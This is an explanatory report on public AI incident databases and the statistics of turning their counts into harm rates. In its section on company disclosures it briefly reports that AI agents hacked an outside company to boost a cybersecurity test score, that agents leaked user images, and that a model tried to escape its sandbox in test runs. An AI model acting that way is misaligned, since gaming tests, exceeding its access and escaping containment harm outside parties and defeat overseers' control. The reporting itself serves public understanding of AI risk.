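# Base rates for AI incidents: the databases and the problems of counting

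## How the main databases find and count AI incidents

An AI incident database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The three best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), an automated news tracker from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries; and the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. Companies can look up what went wrong for others before they launch a product, and policymakers can see what kinds of harm are turning up. People also quote the totals on their own as a rough measure of AI risk. How well the totals measure risk depends on how incidents get into each database.

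### What a forecaster needs from a count

To estimate how likely an AI-related harm is, forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often such events happened in comparable past cases. Calculating it requires a numerator (the harmful events), a denominator (the opportunities for one to happen) and a reference class (the past cases that count as comparable). For robotaxis, these might be injury crashes, miles driven, and driverless trips in American cities. Widening the reference class to all cars with some automation changes the base rate, even if no new crashes have happened.

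An incident database supplies part of the numerator. A simple identity shows which part:

R = E × h × p

R is the number of incidents a database records in some period. E is exposure, the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles, users or conversations. The harm rate h is the number of harms per unit of exposure, so E × h is the number of harms that happened. The recording probability p is the share of those harms that end up in the database. The identity is bookkeeping and makes no empirical claim, but it does show how little R reveals by itself. Take an invented chatbot:

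| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | 100 million conversations | 200 million conversations |
| Harm rate (h) | 20 per million | 10 per million |
| Harms (E × h) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Recording probability (p) | 1% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents (R) | 20 | 40 |

Recorded incidents doubled, while the number of harms stayed the same and the risk per conversation halved. A reader who saw only the last row would probably conclude that the risk had risen.

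The identity holds exactly only if each record stands for one harm, and none of the databases fully meets that condition. Some admit near misses or possible future harms, and all of them sometimes put many victims under one entry. In those cases h has to mean the rate of whatever the database admits, so interpreting it requires knowing the admission rules in detail.

### The AI Incident Database

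Sean McGregor started the AIID as a project of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and whose board they share with civil-society groups. Before that, a few individuals had kept lists of AI failures in Google Docs and on GitHub. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, found those lists hard to search and far from complete, and took two older systems as models. The first was aviation's practice of logging dangerous events as well as disasters. A cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is logged as an "incident", but it counts as an "accident" if it burns somebody. The second was the CVE list in computer security, which gives every publicly known software vulnerability a number that anyone can cite.

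McGregor points out that deaths in air travel per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The AIID borrowed aviation's practice of collecting reports, but it had no equivalent of passenger miles to divide by. It didn't need one for its main purpose, which was to show product managers, risk officers and engineers what can go wrong. But McGregor also hoped researchers would use it to follow trends, such as changes in the rate of incidents involving policing, a search term that returned 14 incidents at the time.

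By December 2022 the project had moved to the Responsible AI Collaborative, but the procedure has stayed much the same. Anyone can submit a link to a public document, usually a news article, and a human editor decides whether it describes an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the editors' working definition of an incident: an "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The harm can be to people, property or the environment.

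Because that definition says "alleged", the editors do not have to establish what happened. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reports that most decisions depend on whether somebody claims that the case meets the criteria. The word "event" excludes risks that have not yet produced a case. A study in which slightly altered street signs fooled image-recognition software does not qualify, because nobody had exploited the weakness. A general warning about deepfakes in online dating does not qualify either, because it lacks a specific example. The editors file such material separately as "issues". Near harms do qualify, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Incident 8).

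The editor must also decide whether a new report belongs to an incident already on file. The AIID distinguishes a report (one article or document) from an incident (the event, with its own number). Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports in 2020. By 2024 the database held more than 3,000 reports on just over 750 incidents, or about four each. Heavy press coverage therefore adds reports but not incidents, as long as the editors match the reports correctly. Matching takes work, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a search method that suggests which existing incidents a new report might belong to.

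Chatbots are hard to fit into this system because a widely used model can make the same harmful mistake with thousands of people, and it makes little sense to open an entry for each case. McGregor and colleagues therefore introduced the "variant", an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. Attaching variants to the known incident keeps the database manageable, but it also means that the number of incidents can stay flat while harms increase.

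In practice, one entry can cover a single event or thousands. In mid-2026 the editors added separate entries for two delivery robots that crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, but only one entry for Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users over harmless images.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD built AIM to run without editors. The project entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, and used news reports as its source. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm: injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD's definitions therefore class near misses as hazards, while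 the AIID counts them as incidents.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a commercial news platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into "events". AIM retrieves the events that carry AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) reads the summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
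3. The same two models then classify each article within an event, this time from its content. The most common label wins. If an event looked like an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard; if no article describes either, it drops out.
4. Another model (o3-mini) writes a title and summary and fills in details such as country, type of harm and severity. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, with preference for outlets that rank highly in their country.
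5. To catch duplicates, the system compares the new summary with those already in AIM, picks the ten most similar, and asks o3-mini whether any of them belong together. If none do, AIM gains a new entry.

The process runs daily on events from one to four days ago. The OECD warns that after four days, further articles about an event are likely to be entered as separate events. A story that returns months later, with a lawsuit and then a verdict, could add several entries. The merging step also misses some duplicates within the four-day window. On 4 December 2026, for example, AIM gained two entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin, which was attributed in both to fears that AI would break its encryption.

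The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method AIM used before November 2024. A trained classifier looked at single sentences and judged whether they described an AI incident involving a given pair of names, such as Tesla and Autopilot. The definition was also looser, covering potential harm and even "deviations from expected performance", and treating a simple statistical credit score as AI. In tests, 89% of the sentences the classifier flagged were real incidents, and it found 90% of the incidents in the test material. These figures may not hold for ordinary news, because the test material consisted of incidents and deliberately similar non-incidents. The OECD says it is relabelling the older entries with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart that spans November 2024 may mix the two methods.

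The methodology text also contradicts itself about output. One passage gives around 10 incidents or hazards a day, another gives 30. The OECD has left the wording alone since at least September 2025, so neither figure is necessarily current. Two outside checks are possible. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from the university's institute for human-centred AI, published monthly totals that appear to include incidents only. And the running total on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which includes hazards, stood at about 16,299 on 10 July 2026, 18,935 on 12 November and 19,660 on 6 December. Dividing by days gives:

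| What the figure includes | Period | Entries per day |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents only | August 2025 to January 2026 | about 11 |
| Incidents only | January 2026 | about 14 |
| Incidents and hazards | 10 July to 12 November 2026 | about 21 |
| Incidents and hazards | 12 November to 6 December 2026 | about 30 |

So "around 10" matches incidents alone at the start of 2026, and "30" matches incidents and hazards together at the end of that year. The match is only approximate, because relabelling old entries can also change the running total.

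There is also no fixed ratio for converting one measure to the other. Hazards made up 2 of the 16 newest entries on 10 July and 11 of the first 17 on 6 December. Three of those 11 were warnings by public figures: the head of MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The incident label is not fully reliable either. AIM filed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff and police had stopped it before the victim lost any money. Under the OECD's definition, that looks more like a hazard. The explanations beside the entries also include categories, such as "beneficial use", that are not in the methodology text, so the OECD has probably changed the classifier since it wrote that text.

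### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

Charlie Pownall, who worked in reputation management, kept one of the early lists that McGregor cited in 2020, and it grew into the AIAAIC Repository. Unlike the other databases, it covers algorithms and automation that may not qualify as AI, and controversies as well as incidents, so a public row over a system can be included without an identifiable injury. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AIID and AIAAIC as otherwise similar: both hold hundreds of incidents, draw mainly on general and trade news, and accept public submissions, which go through editorial review. Pownall also helped write a taxonomy of harms, which Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues published in 2024 and which is meant for a wider public than most such schemes. The repository's broad scope makes it a good place for forecasters to look for examples, but it is not obvious how to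 calculate a rate of harm from controversies.

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT classifies incidents from the AIID and collects none of its own. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that language models label the AIID's reports along five taxonomies, so that users can see patterns such as which types of harm are growing. An article on the AI Incident Database's website describes how a tool of this kind works. A model summarises the incident and classifies the harms in response to one request, then rates their severity in response to a separate request that includes only the list of harms, without the commentary in the original articles. TIME reported that the tool's labels can show that the rise in incidents is uneven, but noted that its makers had not yet fully validated it. MIT's June 2026 update covers a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.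 Better labels would help to define a reference class, but the tracker would still omit any harms that the AIID's editors never saw.

### The headline numbers

Stanford HAI counted 233 incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022. AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, and its six-month average was 326 a month.

More recent AIID figures come from the incident numbers. Daniel Atherton, who edits the database's regular summaries, reports that the editors added 108 between November 2025 and January 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports another 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. By mid-November the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1828, which implies another 210 in three and a half months. That makes 467 new numbers since the start of February, compared with 362 incidents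 in all of 2025.

The two figures count different things, so they do not show a rise of at least 29%. A case gets its number when an editor processes it, which can be years after it happened. The batch from May to July includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake alert that failed in 2023, and at least three dozen of its entries are dated 2025. Stanford HAI cautions that totals for past years keep changing, and the 2025 figure must by now be well above 362. Atherton warns against treating clusters in a batch as a measure of frequency. This batch contains many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there for older cases.

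AIM has a different problem with dates, because its entries follow the news and an old event can appear under a recent date. One entry about South Korean pupils who cheated in exams with smart glasses is dated 9 November 2026, although its summary places the cases in 2023.

The OECD puts less weight on raw totals than many people who cite them. It notes on its monitor that incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses proportions. It sorts the coverage into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks whether each theme's share is growing, fluctuating or shrinking. Using shares adjusts for the general growth in AI reporting, but the volume of news is a poor proxy for exposure. A theme's share can also shrink because journalists have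 turned to a newer one.

AIM's average for the six months to January 2026 is equivalent to about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's figure for 2025. The two databases collect and count incidents differently, so this ratio does not mean that the AIID catches one in eleven of the same events. AIM reads news in many languages and includes whatever its classifiers accept, whereas the AIID's human editors work more slowly and, as Stanford HAI observes, lean towards English-language media and prominent cases. The AIID groups years of reports under one incident number, while AIM may open a new entry after four days. The AIID also counts near misses as incidents, which AIM is supposed to record separately. In terms of the identity, the two databases differ in p and in what h refers to, and no single conversion factor would correct for both.

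Both series show "a consistent and sharp increase", and Stanford HAI takes some reassurance from that. But both also depend on journalists. If newspapers became twice as interested in AI failures, p, the probability that an incident is recorded, would increase in both databases, and both counts would rise whether or not AI had become more harmful.

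## Why a count of records is not a count of harms

The number of entries in an incident database can differ from the number of harms because one entry may represent many harms or none, and because most harms never get an entry. In the identity R = E × h × p, the first problem makes it unclear what h measures, and the second keeps p low.

### What one entry stands for

In June 2026 the US government had OpenAI and Anthropic limit their newest models to approved partners, because it feared that hackers would misuse them. AIM logged this precaution as a hazard, so it added to the hazard count. The entry, the OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), lists the articles behind it and the label the classifier gave each one. Of the first 28 articles, 17 are labelled "hazard" and 11 "complementary information", a category for background news.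 In two cases, a pair of outlets ran a story under the same headline, and the classifier labelled one a hazard and the other complementary information. An event takes the most common label among its articles, so labelling a few of them differently might have kept this one out of the count.

Searches by topic depend on labels too. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for cases in which AI affected workers and counted 600 incidents from AIM and 57 from the AIID. These totals don't show how well each database covers the subject, because the incidents were selected differently. The AIM figure covers only the United States from January 2023 to August 2024, and includes every incident AIM's software tagged as affecting workers, even those about engineers under pressure to build AI systems. AIM marked 35% of these incidents as future threats; without them, the total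 would be about 390. The AIID has no tag for effects on workers, so Ledford searched all 721 of its incidents for words such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the matches, and kept only those in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk on the job.

Composite entries, which describe many cases or a general pattern, can distort a count much more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, wanted to know how often chatbots encourage US users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. For the AIID, a language model picked out the matching entries and estimated how many harms each one stood for. For AIM, the researchers took the matching entries and removed duplicates and composites. Depending on the unit, the same two years look very different:

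| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Harms those AIID entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10-fold |
| Individual cases in those AIM entries | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |

Six of the twelve AIID entries for 2025 describe individual people. Three report safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful answers. The other three are composites, and two of them account for nearly the whole total: a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms. Mengesha and colleagues estimate by other means that there were already millions of such conversations in 2024. The total jumped because publications that each covered a large number of cases were added as entries.

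Many of AIM's 77 matches covered the same deaths or the lawsuits that followed, and others discussed the general tendency of chatbots to respond badly. Removing the repeats and the general discussions left three cases.

Removing duplicates also requires judgement. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the AIID, the AIAAIC Repository and AIM into a single list. They first dropped AIM entries that reported no actual harm. They then used a language model to compare records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and to identify those that described the same incident. They counted a later lawsuit or fine as part of the original incident. The model was instructed to keep records separate when in doubt, because a wrong merge would erase an incident rather than just leave a duplicate. That makes sense for a study of individual cases, but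 it biases the total upwards. Even so, the combined list had only 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them from AIM alone, which was fewer than the 9,218 incidents, excluding hazards, that AIM itself had counted earlier in 2026.

Some cases don't divide naturally into incidents. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The AIID has one entry for the whole scandal, but one per family would be just as defensible and would add many incidents. The editors face the same choice with Russian disinformation. One entry covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, while others cover entire campaigns with many fakes.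 More than a dozen fatal accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot share an entry about a federal investigation, and reports of this kind often lack the details the editors would need to separate the crashes.

Other entries have no identifiable victim. One concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Any harm would have been to society, and there is no obvious way to weigh it against a car crash. It can also be unclear whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues point out that sometimes even the developer cannot find out, for example because the logs no longer exist. A legal duty to report would reduce this uncertainty but not remove it.

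AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make incidents even harder to count. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, describes a case in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated on a message board and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to improve their performance on a cybersecurity test. A database could count this as one attack or as hundreds of incidents, one for each agent that misbehaved. In another case, agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which could count as one leak or as 53 privacy violations.

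### How harms get lost on the way to a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six stages, and a harm has to pass all of them. Suppose that a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, and that each rejection would get its own entry if it reached the end. The figures are invented:

| Stage | What has to happen | Left if 70% pass each stage | Left if 80% pass each stage |
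|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The applicant notices that the rejection was wrong | 700 | 800 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises the software as the cause | 490 | 640 |
| Recording | Evidence of the error exists and survives | 343 | 512 |
| Disclosure | The evidence reaches somebody who reports it | 240 | 410 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 168 | 328 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 118 | 262 |

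A loss of 30% at each stage leaves p at about 12%. If the pass rate at each stage rises from 70% to 80%, p more than doubles, and so does the number of entries, even though the software is no more harmful than before.

Real pass rates vary widely by type of harm. The cases that pass most easily are sudden, dramatic and new, with an obvious link to AI and a victim who speaks English and has the means to complain. Examples include a fatal self-driving car crash and a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral. Discrimination cases that end up in court have a moderate chance. As an example of a case unlikely to pass, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist hears about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone noticing the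 pattern. If the pass rate at every stage were 90% for viral chatbot answers and 30% for credit decisions, 1,000 harms of each kind would produce 531 entries for the chatbot answers and fewer than one for the credit decisions.

This makes it risky to rank harms by how often they appear. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents that involved children, 86% of them from AIM. Sexualisation, for instance through fake nude images, was the main harm to the child in 316 cases, and addiction or compulsive use in 79. Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this four-to-one ratio as a comparison of how common the two harms are. Dependence on a chatbot builds up in private and rarely leads to a single event that a newspaper could report.

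The database's contents also depend on the habits of a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AIID had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Judging by the editors' correspondence, most contributors do not search systematically but send in articles about incidents that they happen to read. A few use keyword alerts or look through foreign-language sources with translation software. If one of the busiest contributors stopped submitting or started reading sources in another language, the mix of incidents in the database would probably change.

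Harms that do reach a database can take a long time to get there. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between incidents in the AIID and the reports about them. The mean delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, and the median was one day for deepfakes since 2021. These figures are not directly comparable, because a few very late articles can raise a mean. The paper's fitted curve for the car delays implies a median of about 17 days, which is still much longer than for deepfakes. The wait for an editor to process the case adds to these delays.

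Because of these delays, counts for the most recent months tend to be too low, more so for cars than for deepfakes. Epidemiologists correct the same problem in counts of new infections by "nowcasting". They estimate from past delays what share of recent cases has already been reported, then scale up the count. If 60% of a month's incidents have usually been reported by this point, 30 recorded incidents suggest an eventual total of 50. Abraham and colleagues used nowcasting to correct the last six months of their car data and the last four months of their deepfake data. This only adds incidents that will eventually be reported, so the corrected counts still leave out those that never are.

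### Whether companies' own disclosures fill the gap

Companies that build and run AI systems see many failures that journalists do not, so their disclosures might add to what journalists report. Allmendinger and colleagues tested one such source, the filings in which companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. They sorted incidents and the warnings in these filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether a company involved had named the relevant type before the incident, and whether it did so in its next filing.

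In half of the cases, the companies did neither. The test was lenient, since even a general sentence about flawed AI could count as a match. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. A database that relied on these filings would have missed more than 98% of the incidents recorded in the public databases.

The gaps also follow a pattern. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but neither Alphabet's previous filing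 nor its next one included the matching type of risk. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose harms to other people mainly when those harms could cost the company money. This fits the purpose of the filings, but it means that they, like the news, tend to miss harms that nobody can easily sue over.

The share of incidents without a matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, largely because big companies began to list more kinds of AI risk after the release of ChatGPT. A forecaster cannot work out how often something goes wrong from a warning that it might. The study also started from incidents already in the databases, so it cannot measure how many harms are missing from them. Of the 9,001 incidents on the merged list, 6,771 involved no SEC-registered company. Mandatory incident reports might eventually help more, but under the EU's AI Act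 they go to the authorities, who have no duty to publish them.

Companies know about many more cases than the public does. In September 2026, unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. The AIID had fewer than 2,000 entries from its entire history, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. In Mills's article, an "incident" was any step by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a guardrail or trying to break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). The total included failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases had caused no known real-world harm.

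A total like this also depends on how much testing a company does. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a test where escaping was the only way to solve the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents and two million would produce 30,000, with no change in the model. The total suggests that the companies have a lot of unpublished data that would be valuable to forecasters, but it is not an estimate of the harms that the databases have missed.

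### When a bias cancels out

Perhaps none of this matters for trends. If a database records 5% of harms every year, twice as many harms will produce twice as many entries, and the missing 95% make no difference to the growth rate. In terms of the identity, the ratio between two years is:

R₂ / R₁ = (E₂h₂ / E₁h₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

If p is the same in both years, the last factor equals one and drops out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument when they compare years, on the condition that the method of measurement stays fixed.

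That condition is hard to meet, because small changes at each stage of the funnel compound. The number of AIID incidents rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. In the invented example, raising the pass rate at every stage from 70% to just over 75% would produce that rise with no additional harms. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the count alone cannot rule it out.

Sometimes the cause of a change in p is easy to identify. The OECD replaced AIM's classifier in November 2024, and the AIID gained a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because Atherton went looking for them. Changes in press attention are harder to spot. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along the road. Cruise took its cars off the streets, and its collisions in California's official records fell to almost zero. Yet Abraham and colleagues found slightly more self-driving incidents in the AIID in the six months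 after the suspension than in the six months before, which they attribute to a spike in media coverage. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the AIID didn't show the drop one would expect if it were tracking collisions.

The overall recording probability p can also change while the probability for each type of harm stays constant. Suppose that a database records 50% of robotaxi crashes and 1% of wrongful loan rejections. In the first year, 100 crashes and 10,000 rejections produce 150 entries. In the second year, 200 crashes and 5,000 rejections also produce 150. The count stays flat even though crashes have doubled and the total number of harms has fallen by almost half. Trends are therefore more reliable within a narrow category than across a whole database, although narrow categories often contain too few incidents to show a trend.

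Even within a category, p may fall as a harm becomes familiar. The thousandth fake nude image in a school is less likely to make the news than the first, so a count could level off while the harm is still spreading. Mengesha and colleagues think that incident reports are the wrong tool for harms that are this common or too private for people to report, and they recommend surveys and data from the platforms instead.

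## Turning counts into rates

You can't calculate a harm rate from an incident database alone, because it doesn't record exposure. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harms and exposure separately, mostly from other sources, and divide the harms by the exposure. Abraham and colleagues instead start from the AIID's own counts and adjust them for exposure. For driverless cars, they could also check the AIID against official records.

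### Estimating harms and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues begin with a question of the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" S is the subject at risk, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. For driverless cars, they ask how many incidents with injury or property damage happen per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year. Analysts who write the question this way have to choose a reference class and a denominator before they look for numbers.

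The analysts then estimate harms and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence they can find:

1. An authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, gives the number directly.
2. Several partial sources, such as surveys and user statistics, allow an estimate when combined.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analysts give no estimate.

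The two trends together determine the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A fifth label, "unclassifiable", is for cases where the evidence is too weak or the trend too flat to classify. The categories don't measure scale, so a harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows, as long as exposure grows faster.

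### The chatbot example

The main worked example is the question of how often chatbots respond harmfully to US users who talk about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues found no source that publishes this number, so they built an estimate in three steps:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers assumed that 18% were in the US, then scaled the figure up to cover other chatbots, using OpenAI's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
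2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all chatbots in both years.
3. OpenAI had also published results on how well its models handled difficult conversations about self-harm. From these, the researchers assumed that 60% of answers were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

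| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Harm rate | 60% | about 33% | down by almost half |

Harmful conversations became more common, but exposure grew faster, so the category is "mitigating".

Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation to show how firm this result is. They assumed that each harm estimate was probably within a factor of 2 of the truth, and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. The simulation drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The more the draws disagreed about the direction of a trend, the more weight a final adjustment moved to "unclassifiable". The result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

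The 58.6% weight is not the probability that the rate fell. Without the final adjustment, the same inputs give roughly 82% for mitigating and 14% for escalating. Both sets of weights also depend on error ranges that the researchers only roughly estimated.

The larger problem is that nearly everything depends on OpenAI's figures. The researchers calculated harms by multiplying exposure by the share of bad answers, so dividing harms by exposure just gives that share back. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore summarizes OpenAI's tests of its own models, weighted toward months with more users. The calculation assumes that Gemini, Character.AI and the rest improved at the same pace, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking. The result might be different for teenagers alone, who feature in most of the prominent suicide cases and among whom Character.AI is popular. The percentages themselves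 are also uncertain, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for its tests. The share of bad answers in ordinary use may have been lower, but models can also get worse over very long conversations.

The incident databases hardly affect the result. The method uses them only to set a floor, because the true number of harms cannot be lower than the number recorded. For 2025, the highest floor from the AIID was 110,025, less than 3% of the estimated 4 million, and the classification would have been the same without it. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the floor usually makes little difference at current levels of reporting.

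Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. On the researchers' own assumptions, the weekly number of harmful conversations peaked in July 2025 and by December had fallen slightly below its January 2024 level, but the yearly totals show only an increase. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is 51,000 people a week, and 60% of those is about 31,000 harmful conversations. In December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million is about 365,000 people, and 8% of those is about 29,000 harmful conversations.

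The method works better for driverless cars, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes. The federal regulator recorded 537 relevant incidents in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The 2025 mileage is partly guesswork, because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from Waymo's announcements and averaged two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Either estimate alone would give a rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both lower than the 2024 rate.

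In three other cases, the researchers could not determine how the rate of harm was changing. They could not tell whether wrongful arrests due to facial recognition were becoming more or less common per search, because nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police. For deepfake investment scams, harms and exposure both seemed to be rising, but the researchers could not tell which was rising faster. For AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, they could not establish a trend in either harms or exposure. Rates of deliberate harm are especially difficult to estimate because attackers do not disclose how often they try and many failed attempts go unreported.

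### Checking the AIID against official collision reports

California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage once a year. These reports gave Abraham and colleagues an unusual chance to check whether the AIID's counts follow the real number of collisions. They compared the two series over what they call 85 months, although the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

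The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship. Squaring 0.123 gives about 0.015, so one series accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Reporting delays do not explain the weak correlation. Shifting the AIID series by up to six months in either direction never raised it above 0.199, and it was never statistically significant.

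They also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", once using the AIID and once using the official reports. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months. Two unrelated series would sometimes agree by luck, in this case 9.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance a method achieves:

κ = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

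A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.062 is very poor.

The test was somewhat unfair to the AIID. In 46 of the 85 months the AIID had no incidents, and the rules put those months in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". The official series never entered that phase, so more than half of the months could not have matched. The phases agreed in 13 of the other 39. The AIID series also included incidents outside California and some that were not collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. And with at most four incidents a month, even a database that picked up a fixed share of collisions at random would produce a noisy series. These problems help explain the poor result, but they would also affect anyone who used the AIID to track collisions.

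Abraham and colleagues then divided the AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The raw counts were flat, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over four years. That would be a large fall compared with the average rate of 1.67. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if there were no real trend, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5%. The 39 incidents in the period were too few to distinguish a substantial improvement from no change. The rate is also flawed because the numerator includes incidents from other places, while the denominator includes only California miles. If companies expanded elsewhere, the rate could rise even if the cars were no more dangerous.

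### Whether experts can do better

Abraham and colleagues conclude that well-informed people can extract the risk from the AIID but a formula cannot. To show this, they read the incidents, set aside those involving Tesla (whose drivers are supposed to supervise the car), and looked for moments when the situation in California changed. They found three: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that showed a second company was expanding, and the October 2023 accident after which Cruise withdrew. According to the paper, two of these match important shifts in the data.

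The paper describes no blinding for this test. The researchers deliberately ignored company safety reports, but they had already analysed the official collision data they were trying to match. They did not convene an independent panel or calculate how well the expert reading agreed with the official phases. The match is also loose. The nearest shifts their algorithm found in the official series were in December 2021 and August 2023, six and two months away from the events they picked.

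A more basic difficulty is that the experts assumed companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, and so attributed changes in the number of incidents mostly to changes in mileage. That assumption may be reasonable, but it means their interpretation cannot show whether the cars became more dangerous. The paper acknowledges that it identified changes in deployment, not in underlying risk. A better test would be to give the AIID entries to experts who had not seen the official data, ask them to estimate the trend in the harm rate, and score their answers.

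### Deepfakes and the choice of a proxy

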